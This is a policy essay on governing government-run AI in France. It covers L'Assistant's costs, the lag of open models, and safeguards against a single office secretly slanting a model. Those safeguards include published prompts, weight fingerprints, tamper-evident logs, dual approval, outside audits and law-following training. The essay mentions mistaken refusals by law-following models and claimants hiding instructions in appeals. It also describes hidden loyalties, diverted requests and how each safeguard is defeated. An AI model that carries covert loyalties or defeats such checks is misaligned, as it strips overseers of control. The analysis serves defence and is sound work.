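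A government that only hosts an open model avoids most of this, but it still needs staff to run the servers, test new versions and secure them. Owning chips or renting them by the year suits steady, heavy use, but chips that serve officials working 40 hours a week are mostly idle for the other 128. A ministry that pays a vendor by the volume of text doesn't pay for idle time, but its bill grows with every new user.

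These costs make it hard to interpret the €700,000, or 70 cents per person, that the French minister's office quoted for extending L'Assistant to a million officials. At €2 per chip-hour, that would keep 40 chips running for a year, which could be enough if a million people used the tool as lightly as the testers did. But the money also has to pay for Mistral's models, and it is unclear what period it covers or whether it includes DINUM's own staff. At an assumed €80,000 per engineer, including employer's costs, nine salaries would use up the whole amount. It would be risky for another government to budget for a million users based on this figure.

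### Officials who use something else

If officials find the approved tool too weak, they may paste their files into another one. The benefits agency's caseworker might put a claimant's appeal into a chatbot on her personal account because it writes better summaries. A foreign company would then have the claimant's medical history without any contract with the agency. The agency's auditors would have no log of the request, and the care the agency took over its own model's weights and system prompts would not affect the summary.

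Letier and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of French public servants may use AI without authorisation. The figure comes from a September 2025 study by a union of senior local government managers, which found that 40% of staff in local authorities used AI tools secretly. It may not apply to ministries, which have different staff and rules. It also doesn't show that staff use AI secretly because approved tools are weak. 73% of towns with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants had no AI project, so many of these employees probably had no approved tool to reject. The inspectors' first recommendation is to give all public servants a secure general assistant.

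The pilot of L'Assistant suggests that a weaker tool can still help. Most testers preferred other AI tools, but a majority said they used unapproved ones less often at work. One tester told DITP, the directorate that evaluated the pilot, that ChatGPT was much better because its answers were fuller and better structured, while L'Assistant's were sometimes short. DINUM might be able to fix the short answers without a better model, since the system prompt can also determine their length.

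Lu and colleagues make the same point about national models in general, which have to compete for users with commercial models people already know. A ministry can block those commercial services on its own computers, but its staff can still use them on their phones. It may protect more data with an approved tool that is nearly as good as the public ones than with a stricter system that few people use.

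### When the trade-off would sharpen

The lag may grow, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones, could fall up to nine months behind. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. American developers have also made it harder to train a rival on their models' answers. Many observers believe Chinese companies have relied on this method, though several of the companies deny it. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every four months, an open model nine months behind could finish tasks about a fifth as long as the best closed model could.

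Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI finding that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 "in intelligence". This appears to be Barry's result, which covers only cyber skills, so it is weak evidence that general ability has already fallen that far behind.

A longer lag would do little harm to a ministry that uses AI mainly to write letters and search guidance. It would matter much more once long agent tasks became ordinary office work, especially for a government that also ruled out Chinese models. Such a government could still keep claimants' files on its own machines and send a rented model other work through its gateway, such as rewriting software that contains no personal data. The choice would be hardest for work that is both sensitive and difficult, such as defending the systems that hold those files.

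Governments outside the United States may not have access to the best closed model. If American developers or their government restrict a model to domestic users, a French or Japanese ministry could not use it even if it were willing to give up control. It would have to choose between an open model and whichever closed models it could still rent.

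## Which safeguards would keep internal control from belonging to one office?

A government that runs its own model still has to stop the few people who administer it from deciding alone what it does. The safeguards require that someone outside this group either see or approve changes to the model, but each covers only some of the ways to change it. The table shows which power each safeguard limits. Its last column applies mainly to France and the European Union, and separates law, existing practice and proposals.

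| Safeguard | Power it limits | What defeats it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts and specification | Giving the model secret instructions | Running a different prompt; slanting the documents instead | Practice at some companies; proposal for governments |
| Signed weights with a public fingerprint | Swapping or altering the weights | A file that was already biased; changes outside the file | Practice for downloads; proposal for ministries' live models |
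| Two-body approval of fine-tuning | Retraining by one team | Two bodies with the same superior | Proposal |
| Logs kept by a separate authority | Erasing evidence | Requests that never enter the log | Law on keeping some logs; separate custody is a proposal |
| Outside audit | Choosing who may test the model | Secrecy rules; auditors without technical staff | Law gives general powers; access to live models is a proposal |
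| Several suppliers | Hidden loyalty in one model | One slanted prompt in front of every model | Practice |
| Staff rights to object | Relying on officials to act on slanted output | A slant that staff cannot see | Narrow right in law; AI accords partly signed |
| Training the model to put law first | Ordering the model to act illegally | Harmful orders that are lawful | Proposal |

### Publishing the instructions

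If DINUM published L'Assistant's shared system prompt and every change to it, journalists and a million officials could read them. A minister could still add a line telling the model to summarize complaints starting with their weakest points, but she would have to defend it in public.

In May 2025 the American developer xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot then brought up a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts afterwards. Users noticed the edit because it was so clumsy, but an edit that only changed the order of points in its summaries could go unnoticed for years.

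Unlike a prompt, a specification of intended behaviour describes what the model should do when its principals conflict, so a tester can tell whether a behaviour is a fault or intended. If the benefits agency's specification requires summaries to present all medical evidence, a summary that omits the psychiatrist's letter violates it. Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping a coup in such specifications and share them with outsiders.

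Publication may also help officials act together. In Filan's *46*, a podcast episode, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, summarises Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. Singh argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers expect one another to accept it, so a minority can win because its opponents do not know how many they are. A slanted prompt is far less serious than a coup, but caseworkers who notice odd summaries may similarly assume that nobody else has.

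An office required to publish its AI's prompt can get around the rule by running a different one, or by removing an inconvenient ruling from the document store. Publishing the prompt also helps a claimant who wants to hide instructions in an appeal, because he can see what he has to override. The agency could withhold the few lines that concern security and show them to an auditor.

### Checking the weights against a fingerprint

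A fingerprint is a weights file's hash, the short code that changes if even one weight does. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. A ministry and an outside inspector could use it as follows:

1. The ministry finishes its fine-tuning and freezes the weights file.
2. The inspector tests that exact file and calculates its fingerprint.
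3. The inspector writes a statement with the fingerprint, version number and date, and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the statement came from the inspector and that nobody has altered it.
4. The inspector publishes the statement somewhere the ministry cannot edit.
5. Months later, a checker arrives unannounced, reads the file on the live server and calculates its fingerprint with her own software.
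6. If the two codes match, the server holds the approved file. If they differ, it holds another file, although the codes do not reveal what changed or by how much.

A machine that reads a gigabyte a second takes about two and a half minutes to do the calculation for a 140-gigabyte file. The method also works for a confidential fine-tune or a proprietary model, because the ministry does not have to publish the weights.

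A matching fingerprint shows that the approved file is the one the inspector examined, but the inspector may have missed a hidden loyalty in it, as auditors often did in experiments. A low-rank adapter in a separate file can also change every answer while the main file still matches, so the inspector has to fingerprint the adapters, settings and system prompt as well. Compressing a model changes its fingerprint. Basel's compressed copy of Gemma could not match Google's original even if Red Hat's work was flawless, so someone has to inspect the compressed version too.

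A match also does not show that the approved file answered a given request, because the gateway may have sent the request to another model. Some chips can sign a record of the software and files they loaded, which helps, but the government then has to trust the chip's maker, often an American company. The inspector can instead use the approved weights to calculate how probable each logged reply was, given its request. A different model's replies would usually include words that are improbable under those weights. If the gateway diverted 1% of requests and the inspector could recognise every diverted reply, checking 300 random requests would catch at least one diversion with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A lightly retrained copy of the approved model would be much harder to recognise, because its probabilities would be almost the same.

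### Logs that administrators cannot rewrite

The replay check depends on an honest log, and the people who divert a request may also control the record of it. A separate authority can prevent them from rewriting the log later without ever reading it. The gateway gives each record a fingerprint calculated from both the record and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the fingerprint method and hₙ is the resulting code. The gateway sends the latest code to the authority every hour. If an administrator later edits record 40, h₄₀ and every code after it change, so they no longer match the authority's copies. The authority holds only codes, so claimants' medical histories stay with the agency. A court that needs the text can order the agency to produce it, then check it against the codes.

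This protects only records that exist, so it doesn't help if an administrator switches logging off before sending a request. To reveal missing records, the caseworker's application could number its requests and report the count separately to the authority. The authority also has to be independent of the office that runs the gateway. If ARIANE, DINUM's successor, ran the gateway and kept the codes, its head could order changes to both.

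### Two approvals, several suppliers

Forethought recommends security that protects against even a developer's senior executives. In a ministry, that would mean the server will not load retrained weights unless both the ministry and an outside body have digitally signed them, even if the director orders a technician to load them.

Requiring a second body to sign off on a retrained model matters because retraining takes few people. Chen and colleagues report that no more than three dozen engineers and scientists developed Thomson in three months, counting from their first experiments with the original Qwen model. A ministry could probably do a smaller fine-tune with a handful of people. The second body would read the training examples, compare the new model with the original, and sign only if it was satisfied.

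Two signatures add little protection if both bodies answer to the same minister, or if the second receives so many versions that it signs without checking them. The rule also doesn't cover changes to the system prompt unless those need two signatures as well. That would slow down harmless corrections, so a government might let one office make urgent changes that expire after a few days unless the second body approves them.

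Using several suppliers can help even if nobody has found a hidden loyalty in advance. Forethought wants governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. France already designs its systems so that it can switch between models, but having several models also lets a government compare their outputs. The transport ministry could run all 1,000 of its grant applications through two models and look for disagreements that mainly involve towns run by the opposition. If it instead split the applications among three models, a slant in one would still affect a third of the towns and might go unnoticed.

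Davidson argues that a secretly loyal 10% of military systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing in the crisis. The stakes in grant-making are far lower, but there too an honest majority of models protects people only if someone acts on their disagreement. Two models can also share a slant because one was trained on the other's output, or because the gateway gives both the same prompt.

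### Inspectors from outside the executive

In many countries, parliaments, courts and audit offices can already demand documents and question officials. But the French inquiry that questioned DINUM's director would have had to run paired requests through the live system, or hire someone who could, to find out whether L'Assistant slants complaints.

An audit office is best placed to check the model regularly. It could hold a permanent test account that looks like an ordinary user's, so administrators can't tell which requests are tests, and it could examine the weights and training records. A parliamentary committee has more authority to demand an explanation, but the government's own majority often controls it. A court can order a remedy, but only after someone discovers the harm and brings a case. All three need technical staff, and Forethought recommends building this expertise in the legislature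 as well as the executive. Secrecy could still block them, as it kept the director from answering the inquiry's question about Palantir.

The United States has recently gone further in arranging outside checks on AI companies than on its own agencies. Reuters' *Des responsables de l'administration américaine ont rencontré jeudi les signataires de l'accord* reports that the companies in the White House accord agreed to recruit an external auditor of model security by 31 December 2026 and to try to convene a committee of independent board members by the end of January. The auditors would examine OpenAI's or Google's controls, but not a line that GSA added to USAi's system prompt.

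### Should the model put the law above its operator?

Another proposed safeguard acts on the model itself, whereas those discussed so far act on people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. If the minister told the benefits assistant to leave out the psychiatrist's letter, it would refuse, because the statute requires the agency to weigh all relevant evidence.

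The first difficulty is that lawyers disagree about what "relevant" means. To train the model, someone has to collect and label examples of lawful and unlawful orders. If the ministry's lawyers do this, the model learns the ministry's reading of the statute and applies it to every appeal. It would be better for an independent body to label the examples, but that body would still be settling questions that courts have not decided.

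Courts could correct the labels, but an appeal might take two years, during which the assistant could summarise hundreds of thousands of files. Until a court rules, the model needs a rule for doubtful orders. It could obey, refuse, or refer the matter to a named official with a written reason. Referral suits office work best, but refusals and referrals have drawbacks too. If L'Assistant handled 35 million lawful tasks in six months and wrongly refused one in a thousand, officials would face 35,000 mistaken refusals.

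Inaction can also favour whoever is breaking the rules, as in Davidson's example of the passive 90%. If an electoral commission's AI stopped work whenever lawyers disputed an order, a government could delay a count just by starting a dispute.

A more basic objection to law-following models is that the law may permit the abuse. Davidson says it might be entirely legal under current American law to program military robots to follow the head of state. He also describes leaders who take power gradually by filling courts with loyalists and changing the law. A law-following model would follow the new law. In a smaller example from Forethought, a developer trains an AI engineer to obey all legal instructions, and it complies with unethical ones that later make a coup possible.

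These objections make the proposal's use narrower than its name suggests. A model could reliably refuse to destroy records a court has asked for, or to score towns lower for their politics, because few lawyers would defend either order. It would help much less against an instruction to begin with a complaint's weaknesses, which is probably legal in most places, and publishing the prompt is a better safeguard there.

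### Who may write the constitution?

Whoever approves the principles from which a government model learns settles many conflicts between its principals in advance. A minister has the simplest claim to this role, because voters can remove her government and she can correct a mistake in weeks. The American rules on ideological neutrality came about in roughly this way. But she also has an obvious interest in a model that obeys ministers.

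An independent agency could keep the principles steady when governments change, as neutral competence requires. But its unelected members would be making political choices, such as how to summarise comments on a family-policy bill. The government usually appoints these members, so it could fill the agency with allies over time.

Parliament can bind a minister and has to debate in public. But it works slowly, whereas Thomson took three months to develop, and it could hardly amend a constitution for each new model. Where the government has a majority, Parliament may also approve the minister's draft with few changes.

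Ordinary people can also help write a model's principles, as Anthropic's 2023 experiment showed. But the organisers still choose whom to invite and how to merge contradictory suggestions. Most participants might also have little sympathy for benefit claimants, who have the most to lose from a slanted summary.

Parliament, an independent agency and the minister could share the work of writing the AI's rules. Parliament would set a short list of rules, for example that the law outranks a minister's wishes and that no model may serve a party. Forethought recommends the second rule for government AI. The agency would consult the public and then expand the list into a full constitution. The minister would add published instructions for her policies, such as giving rural towns ten extra points. Neither France nor the United States divides the work this way.

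Whoever approves the constitution should also approve the trained model's test results, because the model may not follow the text. Chen and colleagues say their custom constitutions are subject to the "current limitations of AI alignment", and Snowdon's political answers improved while its reliability fell.

A government could also abolish these arrangements. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that no one person can remove them all. It adds that even powerful leaders have reason to support limits when they do not know who will hold power next. Politicians should be most open to that argument shortly before an election whose result is uncertain, such as France's presidential election in spring 2027.

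### What the law already requires

French law has required some openness about algorithms since 2016. When an administration bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must tell the person affected and, on request, explain the algorithm's main rules and how much they contributed to the decision. Larger administrations must also publish these rules online. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required notice has been void. The Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the administration's control.

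Legislators wrote these duties for formulas, such as one that calculates a housing benefit. A language model has billions of weights and no list of rules to disclose, although the agency could disclose the model's system prompt and document sources. It is also unclear whether a decision is "based on" an algorithm when a caseworker reads an AI summary but makes the decision herself. If such a decision doesn't count, the claimant may never learn that a model chose which evidence to put first.

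The EU's AI Act sets stronger duties but has postponed them. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. Its rules for high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate eligibility for public benefits, were due in August 2026. An amendment moved the first group of them to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the Act, a public body that uses a high-risk system must:

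- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it;
- register the use in an EU database;
- assign trained people to oversee it;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

A ministry that builds such a system for its own use also takes on the developer's duties, including technical documentation, so self-hosting can bring more legal obligations than renting. But the ministry keeps its own logs, and the Act does not require an outsider to approve a new system prompt. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. An agency might argue that summarising an appeal is preparation, even though a slant could do the most damage in a summary. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

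DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026) also gives French officials a common framework for using AI, but it states that it has no regulatory force in itself. A later head of the directorate could therefore rewrite its advice without a vote.

### Staff rights and the French negotiations

A French public servant must obey her superior unless an order is manifestly illegal and likely to seriously harm a public interest. An order to falsify an appeal might meet that test, but an instruction to begin with its weakest points almost certainly would not. If that instruction is in the AI's system prompt, she never receives it as an order.

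French unions had a chance to strengthen this right in 2026. In April the minister, Amiel, proposed negotiating priority uses of AI and principles for ethics and sovereignty, and reaching an agreement by autumn, according to ATS's *Amiel «propose» une «négociation sociale» consacrée à l'IA* (2026). DGAFP's *Déploiement et utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique* (2026), a notice from the civil service directorate, dates the first meeting to 18 June. The government had opened L'Assistant to a million officials two days earlier, so the unions were negotiating over a system already in use.

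CFDT Fonction publique (2026) asked for the talks to build on a 2022 European agreement on digitalisation in central government. The agreement came from the SDC CGA, a European body for dialogue between unions and government employers. It calls for human control of digital systems, including AI, and gives staff individual and collective rights. CGT (2026), another union, argued at the first meeting that sovereignty involves more than choosing a supplier. It wanted public control over technical choices, data, infrastructure, contracts and governance, which is close to asking who administers the stack.

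APVF's *La fonction publique entre dans l'ère de l'IA*, a notice from an association of small towns, lists several safeguards in the draft: a final decision made by a human, an impact analysis before deployment, regular monitoring, a register of AI systems, and the power to interrupt a system that poses serious risks. Staff representatives would take part in trials and in decisions that affect jobs, skills or working conditions. A new line in a system prompt might not affect any of these, in which case the representatives would have no clear right to be told about it.

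In September, CGT Fonction publique's *Projet d’accord-cadre* demanded a preliminary study of whether each task needs AI, followed by an impact study that could lead to a project being suspended or ended. Grolier (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle dans la Fonction publique*, objected on behalf of the union FO that the text offered general principles more often than enforceable rights. He also complained that officials could still be liable for misusing systems whose workings and training data they do not control. Officials who fear blame for either trusting a summary or departing from it are not well placed to challenge it.

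Both unions also wanted jobs protected. CGT cites the French inspectors' estimate that 1.13 million public employees, about 20%, hold jobs exposed to AI. The unions have the usual reasons for wanting this, but job cuts would also leave fewer officials who can refuse an improper order.

APVF reported that the text was adopted on 15 September, when local government employers signed it. But on 30 November, *Quel que soit le sujet, le gouvernement peine à finaliser des accords* (Lesueur, 2026) described the agreement as still pending, with four unions in favour: CFDT, Unsa, CFE-CGC and FA-FP. FO had made its signature conditional on final demands that the government had not answered. Its answer probably matters so much because French public-service agreements need the support of unions that together won at least half the votes in workplace elections. New elections began on 3 December and could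 change each union's share of the vote.

Two narrower agreements have already been signed. The justice ministry's agreement creates a monitoring committee of staff and management representatives that should meet every quarter, according to Lesueur (2026) in *Signature d'un accord-cadre sur l’utilisation de l’IA au Ministère de la Justice*. The CGT and the SM, a magistrates' union, did not sign it.

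La Poste, the state-owned postal company, reached the other agreement in November with four unions, including CGT and FO. It runs until March 2029 and forbids managers to base decisions about an employee's career solely on AI, as Clubic's *La Poste signe son premier accord sur l'IA* (2026) reports. Employees who get an absurd result can report it to a manager or the data protection officer, who must tell them what came of the report. A benefits agency could adopt the same procedure for AI summaries. The procedure would work best for errors that a caseworker can recognise, so the agency would also need someone outside the team that writes the prompt to compare hundreds of reports.
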